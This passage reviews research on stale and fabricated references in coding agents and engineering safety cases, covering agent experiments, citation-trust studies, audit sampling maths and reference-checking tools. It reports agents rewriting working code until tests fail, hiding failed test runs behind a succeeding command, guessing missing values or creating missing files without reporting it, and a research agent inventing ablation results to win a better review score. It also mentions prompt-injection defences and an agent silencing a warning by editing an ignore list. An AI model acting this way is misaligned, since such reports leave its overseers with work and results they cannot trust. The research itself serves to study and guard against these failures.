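Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, studied what happens when a project's context file contradicts its code. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, tests and a request for a new feature. Each feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as whether to report messages with Python's print function or its logging system. The existing code used one convention and the context file prescribed the other. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, the code used one convention in some projects and the other convention in others, so an agent's general preference for one of them couldn't explain the results. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, did every project twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs.

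In half of the runs, the agents had no information beyond the project itself. They followed the outdated context file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. One reply listed the existing modules as violating the file, as if the code were wrong. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two runs. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

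For the other half, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's settings file, which the agent reads together with the project's context file. The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Neither agent rewrote existing code, all the tests passed, and in all 160 runs the agents reported the conflicts they found.

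Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The agent software delivers the context file as an instruction, while the code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a hostile web page can't take control of an agent by telling it to ignore its orders. The same training gives an outdated rule in the context file priority over the code. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, in which agents follow the most specific instruction.

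The added sentence, which gives precedence to the code, could cause other errors. In all 40 projects the file was out of date and the code was right, but some real teams write rules for code they are moving towards. The team described earlier was phasing out a library, and an agent given this sentence would probably keep using it. The code can also contain mistakes. If somebody in the braking project mistyped the 30-millisecond release delay from DR-14 as 300 in the code, the agent would accept the wrong value.

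Outdated references also cause errors outside experiments. In *Codified Context*, Vasilopoulos (2026) describes using Claude Code to write a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation, guided by 54 files of rules and specifications that together were about a quarter as long as the code. On at least two occasions in 283 sessions, an outdated specification led an agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, a combat specification still named data fields that a newer system had replaced, and the agent used the old fields to calculate damage. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the error. The count of two is a minimum based on one developer's own records, and these errors occurred even though the developer spent one to two hours a week keeping the files current.

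### Agents that meet a missing file

Xu and Wu tested outdated conventions, not missing files, so every reference in their projects could have pointed to something real and passed an existence check. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues studied stale references directly in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026). They found three open-source projects whose context files named a path that had since moved, planted 22 bugs and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix them. They ran each task with the outdated line in place, with it corrected and with it deleted, for 732 runs in total.

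| What the outdated line gave | Runs that used the old path | Runs that used it after the line was deleted | Bugs fixed with the outdated line in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

No run used an old path once the line was correct. The agents ignored the outdated code location because no task required that code, whereas every fix in the first project ended with a test. Deleting the line worked less well than correcting it because some agents guessed the old folder from the project's layout.

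The test program couldn't find the folder, so it ran no tests and stopped with an error. But the agents had shortened its output with a second command that displays only a few lines, and because that command succeeded, the system recorded the whole step as a success. This happened at least once in 64 of the 80 runs. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its own repair ran no tests.

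Agents that used an old path usually noticed and tried again. They reached the right one in 130 of 133 runs, typically within two more steps. The clearest increase in work was for Sonnet, which averaged 7.8 tool calls with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one, though this result was exploratory. A manager who checked only whether the bug was fixed would not have seen a problem.

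Stale references last partly because agents rarely report or correct them. In only 21 of the 133 runs, the agent's final reply told the user about the wrong path. None proposed correcting the context file, and no agent edited it in any of the 732 runs. The agents had been asked to fix bugs, not documentation, so they might have repaired the file on request. Without such a request, the next agent will encounter the same dead reference.

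Recovery was possible in these projects because the files still existed somewhere else. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, removed the target altogether. Their tasks depended on eight values, each recorded in one file, and in some trials they withheld all eight. The agents could not work the values out, so the only correct response was to say so. Whether they did depended on the model:

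| Agent | Trials in which it reported being blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus, in Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Fable, in Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet, in Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku, in Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5, in Codex CLI | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2, in opencode | 0 of 6 |

In most of the other trials, the agents guessed. Haiku created the missing file in three of its eight trials, which resembles the invented packages in Matter's experiments. The samples are small, but Haiku's rate of reporting was almost the same (13.5%) in a separate set of 96 trials. If a design record cites TR-219 for the cold-weather delay, one model may stop and ask for the report, while another may pick a plausible number and continue. The code would then contain that number beside a reference that appears to justify it.

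### How readers respond to citations

People can be just as trusting. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 paid participants each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They saw zero, one or five citations with each answer. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw random citations, which were pages retrieved for somebody else's questions. Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without, and five citations earned no more than one, though random citations earned less trust than relevant ones.

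Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where checking meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. The study didn't record whether anyone read a source. Participants who checked random citations rated the answers 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing the address seems to have been enough to remove the boost that random citations gave to ratings, but 193 answers is a small sample, and the people who checked may already have been doubtful.

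*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which links raised people's trust in AI-written search answers and their willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid. The 4,927 participants, representative of American adults, saw answers with no links, valid links, or links that were broken or invented. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and outside technology jobs. It was statistically clear for only three of the nine topics, so it may not carry over to every subject, including brake testing, which is very different from a topic like inflation policy.

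Studies of user preferences disagree about how closely people look at sources. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes between pairs of AI answers. Supporting and irrelevant citations improved an answer's chances of winning by nearly the same amount (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), and citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect. *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, reports that its users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Readers who know the subject may well judge citations better, which would be encouraging for safety engineering, but neither study tested that explanation.

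Having another model review the document doesn't necessarily help. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a more varied set of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points when AI models were the judges, a stronger effect than among people. The AI judges could not open the sources.

### Reviewers and supervisors

In the *GhostCite* survey, 76.7% of the 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. Among authors, 41.5% admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them, even though 86.7% of respondents said they verify references. People tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, so the true figures are probably worse. Reviewers skip this work because it is slow. In the same project, 16 researchers needed about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references by hand.

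*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, where three to five experts reviewed each paper. These cases show that several expert reviewers can all miss a fabrication, but not how often they do, because the sample includes none that reviewers caught. Reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) said they overlook citations because they lack time or expertise. They liked the idea of AI checking citations but were reluctant to rely on its verdicts.

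Careless citing is much older than AI. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other reference lists without reading the original. The estimate, which is based on how misprints spread between lists, may be too high because an author can read a paper and still copy its reference from elsewhere. But a reference copied without reading the original at least probably leads to a real source.

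There seems to be no experiment on how well engineers catch false references when supervising an AI's draft, which is what companies most need to know. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) provides the nearest evidence, from an automated research system. When an AI reviewer complained that a draft paper had too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, the writing agent often invented some, and its review score went up. Explicitly telling the agent not to invent results didn't reliably stop this. The report concludes that a person would have to check the actual result files to find out which experiments had been run.

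A safety assessor's comment could have the same effect. The assessor might reasonably write "The argument needs cold-weather evidence" in the margin of the braking controller's safety case, and an agent revising the draft could respond by adding a reference to TR-219. People who expect to find the missing evidence may be especially likely to miss that the reference is false.

Close checking also takes time, as the slow merging of inconsistent pull requests and the medicines regulator's experience suggest. In several of the public reports, only outsiders did this checking.

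### What an audit sample misses

An auditor usually can't read everything a large safety case cites. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes reviewers doing "industrial archaeology" to find the argument and its evidence in hundreds of pages. This work can lead them to do superficial reviews of how the document looks. Reviewers also tend to know the system much less well than the people who built it.

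Suppose a safety case cites 400 documents, about as many as the air traffic control case that Odu and colleagues mention, and 8 of them, or 2%, are fabricated. The 2% is an assumption for the sake of the example, since nobody has measured the real rate. An auditor picks 20 references at random and looks for each document. The chance of missing every fabrication is

P(miss all) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

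where N is the number of references, K is the number fabricated, n is the size of the sample, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Here that gives

C(392, 20) / C(400, 20) ≈ 0.66

So two times out of three, the auditor finds nothing wrong. (A quick approximation is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 0.67.) For a 95% chance of finding at least one fabrication, the auditor would have to check 124 documents, almost a third of the total. The fewer the fabrications, the more checks it takes:

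| Fabricated references among 400 | Chance that 20 random checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 380 |
| 4 | 81% | 211 |
| 8 | 66% | 124 |
| 20 | 35% | 55 |

Finding one fabrication is also a modest goal, because the other seven may still be in the document.

These figures hold wherever the fabrications are, provided that the auditor picks individual references at random. Auditors often find it more convenient to read one part of the argument thoroughly, and then the chance of missing every fabrication depends heavily on how clustered they are. If a safety case has 20 branches with 20 references each, an auditor might check every reference in one randomly chosen branch. If a single careless drafting session put all eight fabrications in the same branch, the auditor has a 95% chance of missing them all. If they are in eight different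 branches, the chance is 60%. Checking one reference from each branch makes clustering matter much less, since the chance of missing them all is 60% in the clustered case and 66% in the scattered one.

Auditors may also concentrate on the most serious hazards. Suppose 80 of the references support claims about those hazards, and the auditor takes all 20 checks from that group. If four of the eight fabrications are among those 80, the chance of missing all of them falls to 31%. If none are, the auditor will miss all eight. This can still be sensible, because a false reference for a minor claim does less harm. But a clean result then gives no information about the other 320 references, and an audit report should not imply that it does.

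The formula assumes that the auditor recognises a bad reference on checking it. That's reasonable for an existence check against a complete register of test reports, and a script that can search the register may be able to check all 400 references anyway. Support checks are harder. If the eight bad references are all like the dry-track TR-207, and the auditor spots the problem in only half of those sampled, the chance that 20 checks reveal nothing rises from 66% to about 82%. At an assumed two hours per report, support checks on even 124 reports would take one person about six working weeks.

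### Repairable and unrecoverable trails

When a check fails, the auditor needs to know whether the reference is stale or fabricated. If a colleague merged DR-14 into DR-31, the auditor can use the repository's history to find the new record and see who made the change. Mehtiyev and colleagues similarly took the corrected paths for their experiment from each project's history. Their corrections were short, and the evidence behind the references had never been lost.

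Version history can't repair every stale reference. A test laboratory may have deleted TR-207 from an archive that keeps no old versions, or DR-31 may set a different delay from the one in DR-14. The auditor still has to check that the new target supports the claim. If hundreds of references are stale, the company probably has poor control over its documents, which is itself an audit finding.

TR-219 has no earlier version to restore. The team can run a cold-weather test now, and the brakes may pass, but that new evidence can't justify last year's decision to approve them.

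Finding a fabricated reference should also lower an auditor's confidence in the rest of the document. Suppose an auditor of a document with 400 references starts out 90% confident that the team checked them all and none is fabricated, and gives a 10% chance that nobody checked them and 8 are fabricated. If a random sample of 20 contains no fabrications, the 10% falls only to about 7%. If the sample contains one, the auditor can rule out the first possibility and should expect seven more among the remaining references. A real auditor would consider more than two possibilities and wouldn't arrive at exactly seven. Still, one fabrication is good evidence that the company's own review failed, and whatever let it through probably affected other references in the same draft. A reference to a design record that has since been renamed is much weaker evidence of this, because whoever wrote it had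 a real document in mind.

An auditor who finds a false reference can't just ask for a correction. It makes sense to check every other reference from the same tool, author or drafting session, just as an accountant who finds one forged invoice checks everything else from that supplier. If the company kept no record of which parts a model drafted, the whole safety case may need checking.

### When a dead link is the safer failure

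Dangling references are arguably less worrying than unsupporting ones, because anyone who follows a dangling reference finds out at once that something is wrong. An unsupporting reference gives no such warning. On this view, the reference to TR-219 is a nuisance, while the reference to the dry-track TR-207 could get somebody killed.

Experiments on agents give some support to the idea that a wrong document does more harm than a missing one. Agents sent to a missing path nearly always recovered, whereas agents given a readable but outdated rule mostly obeyed it. Those were different tasks, but Mohammadi and colleagues made a more direct comparison. Their agents chose the better coding practice in 100% of decisions when they had a correct written standard, in 33% when they had only existing code to copy, and in 0% when the standard prescribed the worse practice.

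Readers only discover that a link is dead if they follow it. Li and Aral's participants trusted answers with broken or invented links as much as answers with valid ones, and Ding and colleagues' participants checked only one in ten cited answers. Some agents hide the fact that a referenced value or file is missing by guessing the value or creating the file.

The argument is therefore strongest for a team that tests every reference before anyone relies on the document. Such a team will easily find that TR-219 doesn't exist, and its main remaining problem will be references that don't support the claims they're cited for. In a safety case that nobody has checked, TR-219 looks as sound as the dry-track TR-207, but it has no measurements behind it because it doesn't exist.

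## Tests of methods for checking references

A search of the test laboratory's register would show in seconds that TR-219 is not listed, but it would not flag TR-207, which covers dry-track tests, or any report edited after the safety case cited it. Catching those faults takes slower and less reliable checks, and an argument can be unsound even when all its references pass.

### Whether the target exists

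An existence check is most useful when somebody submits a change. DOCER can run on every pull request, but Tan and colleagues designed it as a drift check, so it looks for names that have disappeared from the code, not names that were never there.

Suppose an agent cites TR-219 in March, and a drift check compares the citation with the laboratory's register in September. The register had no TR-219 in either month, so the check finds no change and doesn't flag the citation. Just checking in March whether the register contained TR-219 would have caught the error.

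Drift checks ignore names that never had a target because many are placeholders or examples, and months later nobody remembers which. The author still knows when writing the document. A later check can also miss an invented name if a target has since appeared, as when an attacker registers a package under a name that a model made up. But a check in March would pass a reference to DR-14 even if the team merged that record into another one in May, so a project needs both kinds of check. In the study of path claims in context files, references that never had a target and references that had lost theirs were both common.

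Tan and colleagues' tool also lets developers list names for it to ignore, such as the name of a deleted function that a change log rightly mentions. The list is an ordinary file in the repository, so an agent could clear a warning by adding the name to the list without changing the comment.

Web links are simple to test. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) passes a link if the server returns status code 200 (OK), a check that needs neither a model nor a person. Published papers are harder to test because the same paper can appear with different spellings, abbreviations and dates. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a tool of the same name that searches three public indexes, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, within seconds. Badalova and Mayr tried it and four similar tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked them all by hand and found 33 with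 problems, from wrong authors to works they couldn't trace.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Most references are good, so false alarms would far outnumber the fabrications caught. If 3 of every 1,000 references in published papers are fabricated, roughly the rate in the largest audit, RefChecker would catch nearly all of them. At the false-alarm rate in the table, it would also flag about 505 good references, and somebody would have to look up each one. Badalova and Mayr attribute the false alarms to errors in reading PDF files, gaps in the indexes and limits on automated searching. In a separate check of 75 references that Naser's lookup had classed as hallucinated, 8 were real.

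Tests on false references alone can't measure how often a tool wrongly flags genuine ones. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that its tool flagged 94 of 100 known false citations, but the test included no genuine citations, so the tool's false-alarm rate is unknown.

Asking a language model whether a reference is real works badly. *GhostCite* tested each of 13 models on 50 valid and 50 invalid references. The models were right 38% of the time on average, while calling every reference valid would have scored 50%. The most accurate model, ERNIE, reached 56% by calling nearly every reference invalid. The models may not have had working search tools.

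*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's accuracy at checking references can vary widely between test sets. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 on 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 that they had falsified. It caught 91% of the false references and flagged none of the genuine ones. On references from real manuscripts, it caught 78% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine ones (48%). Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarm rate instead fell from 94% on the artificial set to 26% on the real one. The paper also reports that models don't reliably run the searches they are told to run.

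Shi and colleagues' system runs its searches as fixed steps and uses a model to compare the results with the reference. On real manuscripts, it caught 95% of the false references and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones. They also built the test, so an independent trial might find a smaller advantage over other methods.

### Copying the reference from a database

The errors are easier to prevent if the model doesn't have to write the reference from memory. In April 2026 Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for the full reference to each of 931 real papers. The request gave the title and one or two authors. The models returned the references in BibTeX, a format that divides each one into fields such as author, year and page numbers. Of 23,103 fields:

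- 83.6% were correct.
- 10.1% were missing.
- 3.5% were partly correct, such as a shortened title.
- 1.8% were fabricated, with no identifiable source.
- 1.0% were substituted, meaning that they came from a different paper or the wrong version.

Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. Even with search, the models were less accurate on less familiar papers, with 92.7% of fields correct for highly cited papers and 65.0% for recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory, but the companies' systems don't show where each field came from.

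One proposed remedy for faulty references is a program called clibib. It takes an identifier or a title and fetches the publisher's record from existing databases, without a model rewriting it. The tests compared two ways of using clibib. In the single-stage version, the model could call clibib while it searched the web and wrote the reference. In the two-stage version, the model wrote the reference first, and a separate program then fetched the record and checked that the titles roughly matched. The model then only had to correct its draft from the record.

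| Model | Correct fields, no remedy | Single-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | Not tested | 94.9% |

With two stages, the share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The model also introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% in the single-stage test. The answer key came partly from the same databases as clibib, which could have inflated the gain. But the gain was larger than average on the three subjects where Rao and Callison-Burch had also consulted other databases.

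The remedy did not fix every error. In the single-stage test, about 11% of lookups found no record. If the model identified the wrong paper, clibib usually fetched that paper's record. Fourteen of the original references had at least three fields from another work, and only two of these became fully correct after the two-stage revision.

An engineering company could apply the same method to its document register. If the agent requested a wet-track braking test, a program would insert the document's number, title and issue exactly as they appear in the register. If the register had no cold-weather test, a request for one would return nothing. This is a recommendation, since the experiment covered only published papers.

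The agent also needs to be able to leave the entry blank when a lookup returns nothing. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test telling models explicitly that they could do this, though the models they tested left out fields more than five times as often as they fabricated them. Blanks were also easier to repair in the single-stage test, which corrected 49% of missing fields and 18% of fabricated ones. In the two-stage test, they were no easier to repair for Claude. In the closest tests, described earlier, giving models an explicit option not to supply an answer had mixed results on forms but worked for missing packages when combined with a firm rule.

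### Whether it is the right version

Rao and Callison-Burch accepted a reference to either the preprint or the published version of a paper. Of the 997 papers they first collected, 134 had both. An auditor can't treat two issues of a test report as interchangeable in this way, because the newer one may contain different measurements.

The simplest safeguard is an identifier that includes the issue, such as "TR-207, issue 1", but it works only if nobody changes an issue after releasing it. Tan and colleagues' tool fetches the code under review by its commit hash, a fixed identifier that Git calculates from the contents and history, so it can refer to only one version. But the tool fetches one of its helper programs by the label "v3", which that program's maintainers can move to newer code.

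A content fingerprint gives any file the same protection. A standard method called SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different one. In the braking project it would work like this:

1. The laboratory issues TR-207 and calculates its fingerprint, which begins 7c1e.
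2. The author of the safety case cites "TR-207, issue 1, section 4" in Sn1 and records the fingerprint beside it.
3. Six months later, an engineer decides that the two longest stops were faulty runs, deletes them from the report and saves it under the same name.
4. A script recalculates the fingerprint before the audit. The result begins b09d, so the script reports a mismatch.

An existence check would have passed, since TR-207 is still there with the right number and title. The auditor can't tell from the mismatch alone what changed or whether the engineer was right, so the archive has to keep the original for comparison. The auditor can then see that the average stopping distance fell because two runs were deleted, and can ask who approved this.

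Fingerprints also produce false alarms, because saving a file again can change a hidden date, which changes the fingerprint. They can't detect a report that was unsuitable from the start. If the track in TR-207 was always dry, the fingerprint will still match. Anyone who can edit both the report and the safety case can replace the old fingerprint with the new one.

A signed record makes it harder for an agent to pass off a fabricated report as real. The laboratory signs the report's fingerprint with a secret key, and anybody can verify the signature with the matching public key. An agent that created a file called TR-219 could calculate its fingerprint but couldn't sign it as the laboratory without the secret key. The signature shows who issued the report, but not whether they did the test properly. The case for using fingerprints and signatures in safety documents is based on how they work,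 whereas Rao and Callison-Burch measured how many errors their lookup removed.

### Whether it supports the claim

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* gives an example of an error that an existence check can't detect. Someone claims that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms and cites an online calculus textbook. The link works and the page is about Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums.

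*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that nearly all the identifiers cited in AI agents' answers to biomedical research questions existed, but 10.6% or 15.9% of them led to a paper that didn't support the claim it was cited for, depending on which of two models judged them. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in a paper.

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labelled. In the table, a false alarm means that a checker rejected a passage that supports the claim, and a miss means that it accepted one that does not.

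| Checker | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 10% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS | 70% | 4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 75% | 3% |

None of the checkers had low rates of both missed bad citations and false alarms. These rates are for scientific papers, not test reports, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better. The checkers differ mostly in how strict they are. When Goo and colleagues adjusted three of them to catch the same share of bad citations, the three raised similar numbers of false alarms. At their usual settings, the five checkers rated anywhere from about 3% to 18% of the citations in the same AI-written answers as unsupported, so a figure such as "3% unsupported" means little unless the company reporting it names the checker. The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad, and 60% to 80% of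 the ones that one checker flagged were acceptable to another.

Goo and colleagues propose setting the strictness from examples. Suppose a team has n citations that people have confirmed to be unsupported, and will accept missing a share α of such citations in future. The checker scores each example for how well the source seems to support the claim. The team sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses score number k as the threshold, where

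k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 25 examples and α at 10%, k is 24, so the checker flags every citation that scores no higher than the 24th example. If a new bad citation resembles the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 26 positions among them, so its chance of being flagged is at least 24/26, or about 92%.

The guarantee depends on how closely the examples used to set the threshold resemble the errors being checked. Goo and colleagues set a threshold using wrong passages from the same paper, which were fairly easy to recognise. The threshold caught 90% of similar passages, but only 37% of a harder set in which the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. In the braking project, a team that set its threshold using reports on pedal wear would probably miss the dry-track TR-207. The wildfire monitor's checker was trained on unrelated pairs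 of this easy kind.

Another approach is to make the writer quote the passage that supports each claim. A script can confirm that the words are in the source, and a reader doesn't have to search a long report for them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested this with 14 models, 222 medical questions and four clinical guidelines. Eleven of the models backed at least 90% of their claims with an exact quotation. But the quotations fully supported only 34% to 79% of the claims they accompanied, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims and full support for 37.1%.

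Most of the rest had partial support. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation didn't include a starting time. The evidence was often available, and when a second model searched the sections Claude had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Telling the models to quote support for every point also helped most of them somewhat. Zhang and colleagues consider their test close to a best case because the guidelines contained the answers.

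A rule like this would stop a simple reference to TR-219, which has no text to quote. It would help less with TR-207, because the agent could accurately copy "mean stopping distance 38 metres" and leave out the line about the dry track. A safety team would need to require a quotation for each condition in the claim, including the road surface, the software version and the release delay.

Retrieving a source before writing doesn't guarantee that it supports the statement either. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes van Dort and Heuss's study of a model that writes from retrieved passages. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

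### Whether the whole argument holds

In November 2025 Yu and colleagues tested four models as reviewers of complete assurance cases. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They reviewed four human-written cases from medicine, cars and computing, using the four review criteria in the guidance on GSN:

- **Argument comprehension:** a reader can follow each claim to its evidence.
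- **Well-formedness:** the structure has no circular arguments, unsupported claims or similar faults.
- **Expressive sufficiency:** the wording and the accompanying documents make the meaning clear.
- **Criticism and defeat:** the evidence is strong enough to withstand objections.

The more detailed prompts also contained rules for reporting problems. A model had to name the faulty element in the form Issue(element, text), explain the fault under Description and propose a repair under Suggest. The researchers varied the prompts and repeated each request five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of them then scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. These are the averages:

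| Model | Plain request | With step-by-step rules | With rules and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The rules clearly improved the reviews. But the scores don't measure what share of the real defects the models found, because nobody had a full list of the defects in each case. When the models rated the cases, their agreement was close to chance (a Fleiss' kappa between −0.16 and 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

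One of the cases was for an infusion pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. Two of its goals had accidentally been given the same label, G3. The goal claiming that the design mitigated overinfusion had no evidence beneath it, while the one making the same claim about underinfusion had a full branch of support. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, which was false for the underinfusion goal. DeepSeek correctly identified the gap under overinfusion and suggested adding "infusion pump test results".

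In one review, GPT-4.1 listed every duplicate label in the pump case, but all four models sometimes missed duplicates and undeveloped goals. An ordinary script could find every duplicate label and every goal with nothing beneath it.

The models also flagged valid external documents as problems because the researchers didn't have those documents to supply. A reviewer without the documents can't tell TR-207 from TR-219, since both are only names in a diagram. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews.

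### Whether a model may check a model's references

The strongest argument for letting a model check whether references support the claims they are cited for is that it saves time. Reading every report cited in a large safety case would take weeks, so without a model many references would not be checked for support. Judging a supplied passage is also easier than recalling a reference from memory. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the judging model agreed with two human annotators about as closely as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.85). However, the annotators were two of the researchers and labelled only 70 cases. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that judging models favoured answers from models made by the same developer.

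Critics can reply that models share mistakes. The tests of package names showed that models from different companies can invent the same name, so a second model may miss what the first one invented. *OpenBioRQ* also provides weak evidence that a model may favour its own citations. GLM-5.1 rejected 56.7% of its own 97 citations, while Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 64.9% of them, even though GLM-5.1 was the stricter judge of two other models' citations. Some tests of checkers also use models to produce the answer key. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* used six. A high score in such a test shows agreement with other models, which may all be wrong.

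On this evidence, a model can reasonably help check whether a report supports a claim, but it is unreliable for checking whether the report exists. That should be checked in the register. To check support, the model should receive the claim and the report itself, without the writing agent's summary, and should quote the lines on which it bases its verdict. Goo and colleagues say that their checker must not be the only safeguard in safety-critical work and that experts should review whatever it flags.

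If a model checks 400 references and approves 380, engineers who read only the other 20 won't catch any faulty references it approved. They should therefore also read a random sample of the 380.
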